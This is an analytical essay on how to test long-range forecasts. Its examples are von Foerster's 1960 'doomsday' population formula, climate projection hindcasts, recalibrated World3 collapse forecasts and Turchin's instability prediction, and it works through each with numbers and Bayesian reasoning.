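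In 2021 Charlie Wilson and colleagues reviewed six ways of evaluating process-based IAMs, including historical simulations, stylised facts and diagnostic comparisons. They recommended combining them because each misses some problems. The piamValidation package, which appeared in 2025, automates some of the routine work by comparing a scenario with reference data and flagging values outside limits that the user sets. It can quickly catch a scenario that starts from the wrong level of coal use or shows wind farms being built implausibly fast in its first decade. A scenario that passes these checks for 2025 may still be wrong for 2070.

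### Past projections of global temperature

Climate models have a better record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with the observations.

The warming in a projection depends on future emissions as well as on the climate's response. Hausfather's team separated the two by dividing warming by the change in forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, in watts per square metre:

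response = warming ÷ change in forcing

Suppose a model's builders assumed that forcing would rise by 0.5 W/m² a decade, and the model projected 0.25 °C of warming, but forcing rose by 0.4 W/m² and the world warmed by 0.2 °C. The projection was a quarter too high. Warming per unit of forcing was the same in both cases, so the model's climate response was correct and its builders overestimated emissions. When judged by warming per unit of forcing, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with the observations. James Hansen's 1988 projection was too warm mostly because it overestimated emissions.

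This corresponds to the GCAM hindcast with true GDP, and it is easier than a full forecast in the same way. Climate modellers can defend it more readily, though, because they do not claim to predict emissions, and because the response they are testing should stay the same whatever people do, since carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation just as it did in 1970. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite Hodges and Dewar's four conditions for validating a model of a system. The variables must be observable, the data ample, and the relationships constant both over time and when conditions outside the model vary. Scher and Koomey, whom they also cite, think economies fail the two conditions about constancy, because technology and behaviour change.

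A good match to global temperature is stronger evidence for climate models than a good match to world population is for World3, although both outputs are single smooth curves. Climate models rest on physics that scientists have confirmed in laboratories and from satellites. The earliest projections also predicted warming that a forecaster would have missed by extending the recent record, because the world had warmed little or even cooled slightly between the 1940s and the early 1970s. A model can therefore predict a change of direction before it appears in the data, if its mechanism is right and has been tested elsewhere.

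### A formula that reaches infinity

The best-documented out-of-sample failure of a simple world model is a 1960 population forecast. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, *Science*, 4 November 1960) predicted that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Their starting point was the logistic curve, in which growth slows as a population becomes crowded. They accepted it for fruit flies in milk bottles, but argued that people communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population. In its simplest form the equation is

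yearly growth = *c* × population × population

Twice as many people produce four times the growth. The consequence is easiest to see from 1 ÷ population, which changes each year by −(yearly growth) ÷ population². Putting in the equation gives

yearly change in (1 ÷ population) = −*c*

So 1 ÷ population falls by the same amount every year. A quantity that does this reaches zero at a definite date, and when 1 ÷ population is zero, population is infinite. Calling that date *D* and writing *K* for 1 ÷ *c*,

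population = *K* ÷ (*D* − year)

An exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite date, because its doubling time stays fixed. Under this formula, each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. With 67 years left in 1960, the next doubling would take about 34 years, then 17, then 8, then 4, and infinitely many would fit before the end date. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

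Von Foerster and colleagues allowed the remaining time to have an exponent, *k*, and chose all three constants by least squares, the method that minimises the squared errors:

population = *K* ÷ (*D* − year)^*k*

| Constant | Fitted value | Stated error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *D*, the date | 2026.87 | ± 5.50 years |
| *K* | 179 billion | ± 14 billion |
| *k* | 0.990 | ± 0.009 |

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" uses 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, excluding any that seemed to copy another. Its formula has a typical error of about 7 percent, which is impressive for a curve with only three constants. The calculation left out the 1958 figure. For that year the formula gives 2.7 billion people, and the actual figure was about 2.9 billion.

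The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. The figure is given to a hundredth of a year, or nearly four days, but its stated error is about 2,000 days in either direction, so the fit could not have identified a particular day, or even a particular year.

The paper also argued that the date was becoming more certain. It said that, with the evidence of their times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 the extrapolation went only 4 percent beyond the last observation, and the paper put its uncertainty at roughly ten years. But the 4 percent is a share of the years since Christ, and in that time the formula has the population grow from under 3 billion to infinity. The margins of error measure how much the data scatter around the curve, assuming the curve is right,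 and don't account for the possibility that the population might stop following it.

### Ahead of schedule until 1993

The formula predicted the population for every later year. The table gives its mid-year values and the United Nations estimates, in billions. The last column is a naive benchmark that continues the growth of the 1950s, when the population rose from about 2.5 to 3.0 billion, or 20 percent in a decade.

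| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Formula's error | Growth of the 1950s continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | −12% | 3.9 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | −6% | 4.9 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 | +15% | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.8 | +267% | 9.0 |

*Science* published two more pieces on the prediction while it still looked good. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists them as James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" from July 1975 and Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from September 1987. Both titles fit the figures. In 1975 the world had about half a billion more people than the formula predicted. The population reached 4 billion six years earlier than predicted, and 5 billion two years earlier.

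But the population's lead over the formula was shrinking, and the 1987 data were enough to show it. According to *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987), the world had passed 4 billion only 13 years earlier and its growth was slowing. Between those two dates the population rose by 25 percent, while the formula's population rose by 33 percent. With population in billions, 1 ÷ population fell from 0.25 to 0.20, or about 0.0038 a year, whereas the formula required a fall of 0.0053 a year. The population was still ahead of the formula's schedule in level, but its slope showed that it was growing too slowly to keep to that schedule.

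Turner's tests of World3 would not have caught the problem either. In 1990, thirty years after publication, the formula's population was 4 percent below the UN figure, its growth over the previous five years was about a third too fast, and its NRMSD since 1960 was about 9 percent. Turner's tolerances were 20, 50 and 20 percent, so the formula would have passed all three tests while forecasting an infinite population within 37 years. This weakens the case for treating BAU's good fit as support for the collapse it projects, although World3, unlike the formula, produces several variables and represents the causes of each.

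Comparing the formula with the benchmark would have raised doubts about it earlier. Continuing the growth of the 1950s gave closer predictions than the formula at every date in the table, including 1975 and 1987, when the formula seemed to be doing well.

Population fell below the formula's prediction in about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), and population data support this. The formula was most accurate that year because the two curves crossed, and its error then grew very quickly. The formula's stated margins are too small to explain the error. Even with the doomsday date moved 5.5 years later and the other two constants set to the ends of their ranges that give the smallest population, the formula predicts 14 billion people in 2020.

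There are two explanations of what went wrong. The interactive page *End of the world in 2026?* suggests that the formula lacks the limit on resources that the logistic curve has. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." Cohen's explanation fits the record better. If shortages had stopped the acceleration, deaths should have risen. Instead, the global birth rate fell to about half its 1960 level. A modeller who added a resource limit to the formula could therefore have matched the slowdown in total population for the wrong reason.

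### How seriously to take the date

Several reassessments of the paper appeared when 13 November 2026 arrived. Cohen calls the exact day a birthday joke that suited the story but had no scientific support. MacEachern told Gibbs that its authors probably did not believe humanity would end on that day, and that the theatrical date made readers remember an analysis most of them could not follow.

In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026), who discussed von Foerster's paper with him, says it was meant to show that forecasting with a model whose rules never change is hopeless. It was also meant to urge people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it. On this reading, the failure of the extrapolation confirms the point about forecasting, because complex systems adapt and regulate themselves.

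The paper's subtitle makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as before, and its last page calls for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population steady. Von Foerster and colleagues estimated that this would require roughly halving the birth rate, with families of slightly more than two children. That is close to what happened, though mostly without the legislation and heavy taxes that the paper mentions among the proposals. So Cohen's criticism is right about the equation, which doesn't account for people choosing to have fewer children, but von Foerster and colleagues did consider that they might.

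Still, parts of the paper read as serious prediction. The authors defended the fit, said they could predict doomsday within about ten years, and concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would go on feeding everyone for at least three more generations. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, notes that they were right to expect human ingenuity to keep the world mostly fed. They also answered their critics in the journal, and in 1962 published a reply titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The World3 team relied on much the same distinction ten years later. The statement that population would become infinite if it kept to the curve is algebra, and no data could refute it. But the claim that the data could date the event to within a decade was a forecast, and it failed.

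### A new peak from the same curve

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted von Foerster's curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that it holds only from about 1700 to 2000, with the singularity moved to 2030. Before 1700 the population followed a slower curve that would not have reached infinity until 3130. Von Foerster had fitted a single curve to both periods. A forecaster in 1700 with perfect data would have extended the slower curve and predicted about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the actual number, because the Industrial Revolution was not in the record. That error is in the opposite direction from von Foerster's.

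The data also constrained the constants only loosely. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette, using data up to 2000, fitted singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. A later date and a larger exponent compensate for each other, much as the ceiling and growth rate of a logistic curve do.

To keep the population finite, Yakovenko rounds off the curve with a new constant, *w*:

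population = *K* ÷ √((2030 − year)² + *w*²)

Far from 2030, the new constant, *w*, has little effect, and the results are close to those of the old formula. Near 2030, it keeps the population from going to infinity, so the population peaks that year at *K* ÷ *w*. With *w* at 32 years and *K* at 263 billion, the peak is about 8.2 billion. The curve is symmetrical, so the model predicts that the population will return to its 1998 level, about 5.8 billion, by 2062. The UN's medium projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s.

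Yakovenko set *w* using data from the slowdown years, so the close fit up to 2023 is not an out-of-sample success. The shape of the forecast also comes largely from the formula used to round off the singularity. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier applied the same idea to yearly growth instead of the population itself, which makes growth peak and the population level off without falling. Yakovenko rejects this version because it puts the peak in growth at the singularity, in 2030, whereas growth had peaked by about 2000. This is a fair objection to Kapitza's formula, but it doesn't establish that the population must decline as fast as it rose. Neither equation represents births, deaths or the age of the population.

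The relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide also broke down after 2000. Yakovenko finds that from 1700 to 2000 the concentration rose almost in proportion to population, by 17.7 ppm for each additional billion people. Population growth then slowed, but the growth of carbon dioxide did not. Someone using one as a proxy for the other could not have foreseen this from the earlier data.

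Yakovenko's forecast can already be tested. For the middle of 2026, the rounded curve predicts population growth of about 0.3 percent a year, falling to zero in 2030, but the actual rate is still above 0.8 percent. DeGeurin gives the population in October 2026 as about 8.3 billion, already slightly more than the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion. The World Bank figures that Yakovenko fitted run a little lower than the UN figures DeGeurin uses, but they have probably passed the maximum too, since the World Bank counted 8.06 billion people in 2023 and the world adds roughly 70 million a year. Yakovenko writes that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history and would leave the main findings intact. But a peak in 2050 would contradict the fitted curve, which has the population falling by more than 1 percent a year by then.

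## Forecasting a collapse that is not in the data

Von Foerster's formula failed because it only let population growth speed up. World3's equations can produce a turn from growth to decline, which gives it an advantage over a fitted curve. But the world economy has not yet made the turn that World3 predicts, and a turning point is much harder to test than a trend.

A forecast that factory output will grow 2 to 4 percent a year can be checked every year, but a forecast that growth will end in about 2025 can be checked only once, and that may take years because output also falls in ordinary recessions. World manufacturing shrank in 2020 and then grew 8.9 percent in 2021, according to the UN progress summary *Industry, innovation and infrastructure*. A forecaster who had announced in 2020 that output had peaked for good would have seemed right for about a year.

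There is also only one world economy. World3's builders and the teams that later recalibrated the model had data only from its growth.

The relations in the model may also change once output falls. Nebel and colleagues describe and date the fall, but they also write that the connections in their recalibrated World3 are "only valid for the rising edge" of the curves. Many of the equations describe social and economic behaviour, which they expect people to reorganise in a collapse.

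World3 uses a lifetime of 14 years for industrial capital. That figure describes a growing economy, where firms scrap machines partly because better ones are on sale. In a decline, they might repair the old ones instead. If all investment stopped, a stock with a 14-year lifetime would halve in about ten years, and one with a 28-year lifetime in about 19. Data from the period of growth don't show which lifetime would apply in a decline.

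It is unclear whether World3 makes the decline too gentle or too steep. Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, points out that the model leaves out bridges, railways and houses, which last around 50 years and need more and more capital and energy for repairs, so the real decline could be steep. Jorgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, expects renewable energy to make it much gentler. Warm admits to being unable to judge which is right.

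### Dates for the peak

The table lists the main forecasts that give dates. Warm read several of the dates from published graphs, so they may be off by a year or two.

| Forecast | Peak in industrial output | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World3 reference run, 1974 | 2015 per person, about 2018 in total | Population peaks in 2030 |
| Randers, in the book *2052*, 2012 | About 2045 | Many curves flatten slowly instead of falling steeply |
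| Nebel, 2023 | About 2023 | Collapse between 2024 and 2030, caused by resource depletion |
| Bardi, 2025 | About now | Food falls at about the same time, population a few years later |
| Warm, 2026 | About now | Population falls from about 2030 |

Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak because the data on resources and pollution are so poor. That warning is hard to reconcile with a seven-year window for the peak.

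Ugo Bardi (2025), in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, takes their dates more seriously. Bardi accepts that the original forecast, a peak in output per person between 2010 and 2020, came too early, but thinks it reasonable that a fifty-year-old calculation needs some adjustment. Bardi argues that the collapse is now so close that modellers can almost forecast it as meteorologists forecast the path of a tropical storm, though even hurricanes may change course at the last moment.

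The comparison with storm forecasting is too favorable to World3. A storm's predicted landfall usually settles as the storm approaches, but World3's predicted peak has moved later as its date approached, from about 2018 to about 2023 and then to about 2026.

Each new fit moved the peak by enlarging the resource stock. Nebel's team raised it from 1 trillion units to 1.3 trillion, and Warm raised it to 1.55 trillion. By Warm's reading of the 1974 runs, doubling the stock delays the industrial peak by about 17 years. If every doubling has the same effect,

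delay in years = 17 × log₂(new stock ÷ old stock)

Increasing resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion then delays the peak by about four years. Each year of delay takes only 4 percent more resources, and nobody knows the world's resources to within 4 percent. A modeller could refit World3 every year and find each time that the peak was about to come. Revising a date in light of new data is legitimate, but if such a small adjustment can always save the forecast, the data can't refute it.

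### Warm's single parameter

Warm ran World3 with the parameters that Nebel and colleagues published and reproduced their graph, in which industrial output collapses in 2025 or earlier. No such collapse had occurred. Warm blamed the economic data for 2020 to 2022, which the pandemic had distorted, and then adjusted only the resource stock until the model's industrial output best matched world production of motor vehicles.

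This fit adjusts only one parameter, so it avoids the worst problems of a search over 35 parameters, but it still depends heavily on its proxy, vehicle production. Vehicle production peaked in 2017 and again in 2025, so a model fitted to it will tend to put the peak of all industry around the same time. Warm also found that vehicle production could be consistent with any of three resource stocks, depending on what happens in 2026 to 2028.

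To check the figure of 1.55 trillion, Warm used Hubbert linearisation, a method for estimating how much of a resource people will ever extract. It assumes that total extraction to date follows a logistic curve. In that case

yearly production ÷ total to date = *r* × (1 − total to date ÷ final total)

so a plot of the left side against the total to date gives a straight line, which reaches zero at the final total. For the world's coal, oil and gas, the line pointed to 2.05 trillion tonnes. When Warm treated China separately, the estimates were 1.55 trillion tonnes for the rest of the world and 0.25 trillion for China, or 1.8 trillion altogether.

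The match between the two figures of 1.55 trillion is probably a coincidence. The fuel estimate excludes China, although the vehicle data include it, and it is measured in tonnes, while World3 uses an invented unit that covers all nonrenewable resources. Warm asks whether the two are comparable but does not answer. The method also assumes that production will peak when half the resource is gone, so its results cannot be evidence that a peak is coming.

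### Industry and food up to 2026

The 1974 date for industrial output was wrong. According to the UN, manufacturing value added (the value factories add to their materials) rose 18 percent between 2015 and 2025, from $1,657 to $1,956 per person at constant prices. The reference run has output per person falling over those ten years.

Nebel's industrial peak looks wrong too. World manufacturing grew by 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.7 percent in 2025, and output per person was about 4 percent higher in 2025 than in 2023. Gweder and Silungwe (2026), in *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1*, a data brief from the International Monetary Fund, report that industrial production rose 0.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Factory managers surveyed by S&P Global (2026) then reported the largest quarterly gain since 2021, and another solid rise in July.

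These series measure value, and statisticians count a better machine as more output even if it contains no more steel. World3's industrial output depends on physical resources, so a defender could argue that physical output has peaked while value added has kept rising. That may be true for some goods. But the historical comparisons that favoured World3 used much the same kind of industrial series, so a tester can't fairly switch to tonnes only after the value series contradict the model.

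Bardi and Warm both rely on Europe's troubles, which are real. In *Industry Report December 2025* (2025), BDI, the main German industry federation, expected German manufacturing to shrink by 2 percent in 2025, its fourth yearly fall in a row. According to Eurostat's *Industrial production up by 0.2% in the euro area* (2026), industrial production in the euro area was 1.5 percent lower in September 2026 than a year earlier. Output of non-durable consumer goods fell by 7.5 percent, while the other four product groups all grew slightly. Ireland's industrial output fell by 19.1 percent.

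Meanwhile, Chinese industrial output rose by 5.3 percent in the first three quarters of 2026, according to official data reported in the state-owned Global Times (Tao and Chu 2026, *China's value-added industrial output rises 5.3% in first three quarters*). Bardi's introduction to Warm's article names Chinese expansion as one cause of Europe's decline. If production has moved from Germany to China, Germany's losses are weak evidence about total world output, and World3 models only the world as a whole.

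A defender could reply that a global collapse might begin in some regions, as Mesarovic and Pestel's ten-region model suggested. Between 2015 and 2025, manufacturing value added per person fell by 16.7 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean, while it rose by 47.9 percent in Central and Southern Asia. World3 cannot represent regional changes, so a regional decline can neither confirm nor refute its forecast.

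In these runs, food falls along with industry. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization forecast in December 2025 that the 2025 cereal harvest would reach a record of about 3 billion tonnes, nearly 5 percent more than in 2024. Good weather can produce one record harvest, so this is weak evidence about a trend. Warm's own comparison, with data up to 2023, showed no sign of a peak in cereals or meat and a possible slight decline in fish after 2018.

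### Population by 2030

The reference run's population peak in 2030 already looks unlikely. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which repeats UN projections, gives a world population of 8.30 billion in July 2026, growing by 0.83 percent, or about 69 million people, a year. Around 132 million people are born each year and around 62 million die, so a peak in 2030 would require deaths to more than double, births to fall by about half, or some combination of the two. For comparison, the World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021 together.

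The figures for 2026 are projections that the UN made in 2024, so they would not reflect a sudden rise in deaths since then. National death registers would, and a doubling of deaths would be hard to miss. Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024) reports that the UN expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Bardi's introduction to Warm's article also treats the shrinking populations of industrialised countries as a forerunner of global decline. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) does project that the population of a group of countries including Japan and Russia will fall by 14 percent over thirty years. But in Japan, for example, the cause is low fertility, and people live longer than almost anywhere else. In BAU, the population falls because hunger and poor health care raise the death rate. If the world's population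 shrank because couples wanted fewer children, it would match BAU's population curve after 2030 but contradict its mechanism.

### Early signs that reversed

Nebel and colleagues thought the decline might already have begun, because the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, education and income, started to fall after 2019. Its education component fell from 2021, and in 2020 the world death rate rose for the first time since 1964.

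All of this happened during the pandemic. The same article says that World3 cannot reproduce short-term events such as the 2008 financial crisis or Covid-19, so it is odd to read the effects of Covid-19 as signs of the collapse that World3 projects. The education figure fits the model especially badly. World3 calculates its education index from economic output, so education should fall when the economy does. But in 2021, when the real index started to fall, manufacturing grew by 8.9 percent.

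Most of the signs have since reversed. The HDI had recovered from the pandemic by 2023 (Taipei Times, 2025). Life expectancy was rising again and reached 73.3 years in 2024, according to UN figures reported by Dawn. The recovery in the combined index doesn't prove that education recovered, because gains in health and income could hide a loss there. But the education component averages the years of schooling adults have had and the years children can expect. Adults do not lose years of schooling, so the fall in 2021 probably reflected children's prospects during school closures, and those prospects can recover quickly.

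The slowdown since then is better evidence for the pessimists. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* found that the HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, the slowest progress outside the pandemic since the index began, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. According to UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, every developing region remains below its earlier path, and the number of people in multidimensional poverty has risen for the first time since measurement started in 2010.

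Slow growth in the Human Development Index (HDI) could mean that it is near its peak, that it is levelling off or that it has had a bad year. The UN Development Programme blames conflict, food insecurity and a volatile climate for weakening countries' ability to recover. Its headline projection, that the world will reach "very high human development" around 2060 instead of 2030, mainly extrapolates from one slow year. The remaining gap of about 0.035 would close in seven years at the old pace and in 35 at the new one. Several years of falling HDI without a pandemic would be much stronger evidence of collapse.

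### What a good fit is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it will not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = probability of the data if collapse is coming ÷ probability of the data if it is not

Suppose someone puts the probability of a collapse this century at 20 percent before looking at World3's fit. The odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. If the record up to 2020 is 10 percent more probable in a world heading for collapse than in one that is not, the likelihood ratio is 1.1. Multiplying the odds by 1.1 gives 0.275, which is a probability of 0.275 ÷ 1.275, or about 22 percent.

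A likelihood ratio close to 1 is realistic, because BAU2, which ends in collapse, and CT, which doesn't, matched the data about equally well in Branderhorst's comparison. The ratio could just as well be 0.9, which would lower the probability from 20 percent to 18. Raising it to 50 percent would take a ratio of 4.

Small likelihood ratios can be multiplied into a large one only if the variables are independent. Eight independent variables with a ratio of 1.1 each would give a combined ratio of 2.1 and raise the probability to 35 percent, but most of the variables rise with the economy.

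The ratio also depends on what counts as collapse. Branderhorst treats CT as a moderate decline. Nebel and colleagues describe it as a collapse postponed to the end of the period, with some steep falls, and say that only SW avoids overshoot and collapse. They may be thinking of the 1972 version. If CT counts as a collapse, comparing it with BAU2 can only help to determine when a collapse will come and why.

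Data from after 2020 can better distinguish between the scenarios, because they diverge then. Suppose the 20 percent probability of collapse is split evenly between a collapse that begins by 2030 and a later one. Suppose also that manufacturing growth as strong as that of 2024 and 2025 would have a 10 percent chance of occurring if an early collapse were coming, and a 50 percent chance otherwise. All these probabilities are invented for illustration.

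| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of such growth | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapse begins by 2030 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Collapse begins later | 10% | 50% | 11% |
| No collapse this century | 80% | 50% | 87% |

Two years of growth make an early collapse much less likely but barely affect the chance of a later one. So Nebel's dates can be badly wrong without much weakening the general claim in *The Limits to Growth*.

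The final probability then depends almost entirely on the starting one. With a likelihood ratio of 1.1, a sceptic who starts at 2 percent ends at 2.2 percent, and a pessimist who starts at 60 percent ends at 62 percent. They disagree about the structure of the economy, such as how easily it can replace scarce materials, and a century of growth does little to settle that. Modellers in the same tradition have changed their minds about structure. For the fiftieth anniversary of the 1972 book, they built Earth4All, a system dynamics model with separate regions and a measure of social tension. Nebel and colleagues report that its two main scenarios no longer contain sharp declines. In the worse one, well-being falls gradually as climate change and social tensions intensify.

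### Turchin's forecast for 2020

A forecast of social trouble can be tested if it gives a date, and at least one such forecast has done fairly well. In February 2010 Peter Turchin, who applies mathematical models to history, wrote in a letter to *Nature* that the next decade would probably bring growing political instability in the United States and western Europe. He pointed to stagnant wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees and rising public debt. American unrest had also peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could come around 2020.

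The model behind this reasoning multiplies three pressures:

political stress = popular discontent × competition among elites × weakness of the state

The pressures multiply one another, so each makes the others more dangerous. A poor and angry population is less dangerous if the elite is united and the government is solvent.

In 2020 Turchin and Andrey Korotayev published a retrospective assessment in *PLOS ONE*. They found that the numbers of anti-government demonstrations and riots recorded in an international data archive had both risen sharply during the decade in the United States, the United Kingdom and several other large western European countries.

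The forecast was a real test because it came first and unrest could have stayed flat. But the test was fairly lenient, because the 2010 letter set no threshold for success, Turchin helped to grade the result, and three peaks are little evidence for a cycle. Protests also spread in many other parts of the world in the 2010s, so a shared cause such as social media might explain the rise without any of the three pressures.

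Even so, Turchin's success is probably stronger evidence for his theory than the long match with growth is for World3. If unrest rises in half of all decades anyway, and Turchin's theory made a rise 90 percent probable, the likelihood ratio is 1.8, which would raise a 20 percent belief in the theory to 31 percent. Unlike World3's builders, Turchin could also draw on many earlier cases of the event he was predicting, because political breakdowns are common in history.

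### Results that would count against each forecast

A forecast with a date needs a result that would count as failure and a time to check it. The tolerances below are illustrative.

| Forecast | What would count against it | When it can be checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 run: industrial output per person peaks in 2015 | Output per person higher in 2025 than in 2015 | Already failed |
| 1974 run: population peaks in 2030 | More people in 2035 than in 2030 | 2036 |
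| Nebel: collapse between 2024 and 2030 | Manufacturing output per person no lower in 2030 than in 2023 | 2031 |
| Bardi: industry and food collapse about now | Output per person of both higher in 2030 than in 2025 | 2031 |
| Warm: industry peaks about now | Vehicle production in 2028 at least 5 percent above 2025 | 2029 |
| Randers: industry peaks around 2045 | Output still growing in 2055, or a lasting fall that begins before 2035 | 2035 to 2056 |
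| Turchin: more instability by 2020 | No increase in demonstrations and riots from 2010 to 2020 | Passed |

A peak in fossil fuel use would be a poor test of BAU, because fuel use can fall when fuel is scarce or when people have found something better. Warm thinks world oil production has probably peaked, with nearly equal highs in November 2018 and August 2025, and expects Chinese coal to peak about now. China's carbon dioxide emissions fell by 0.5 percent in 2025, which the UN attributes to the growth of renewables. Measuring the extraction share would show which explanation is right. If fuel use falls while the extraction share stays low, the cause is substitution, which Solow and Nordhaus said World3 left out.

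### Warnings that people may act on

Some people who work with World3 would reject the whole table. Branderhorst writes for the Club of Rome that the data comparison and the 1972 book were warnings, not predictions of the end of the world, and that people can still decide where the future data points fall. *The Limits to Growth* described what would happen if the system did not change, so a world that changed course and avoided collapse would vindicate it.

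People sometimes act on warnings. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would deplete the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the worst damage did not occur. Scientists don't count this as a failed forecast, because they can measure how far emissions fell and calculate what would have happened otherwise.

World3's defenders can do something similar by listing beforehand the changes that would prevent the forecast collapse, such as smaller families or less resource use per dollar of output. If collapse failed to come, they would put the changes that people actually made into the model and run it again. A run that no longer collapsed would support the claim that people had escaped by changing course, while a run that still collapsed would show that the model was wrong. Like the GCAM hindcast with true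 GDP, this test separates mistakes about people's choices from mistakes about the consequences of those choices.

Nebel and colleagues write that people largely ignored the 1972 warnings and that society has failed to make the systematic change needed to prevent collapse. If that is true and industry is still growing in 2031, nobody can defend the forecast by saying that the warnings prevented the collapse.

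*The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) treats the scenarios as mainly normative. It argues that their design ranks possible futures, since every path based on growth, capitalist or socialist, leads to collapse and only simultaneous limits on population, industrial capital and pollution avoid it. That reading explains why *The Limits to Growth* survived so many factual objections. But the advice to stop growing still rests on the claim that continued growth ends in collapse, so a reader who doubts that claim has no reason to follow the advice on World3's authority.
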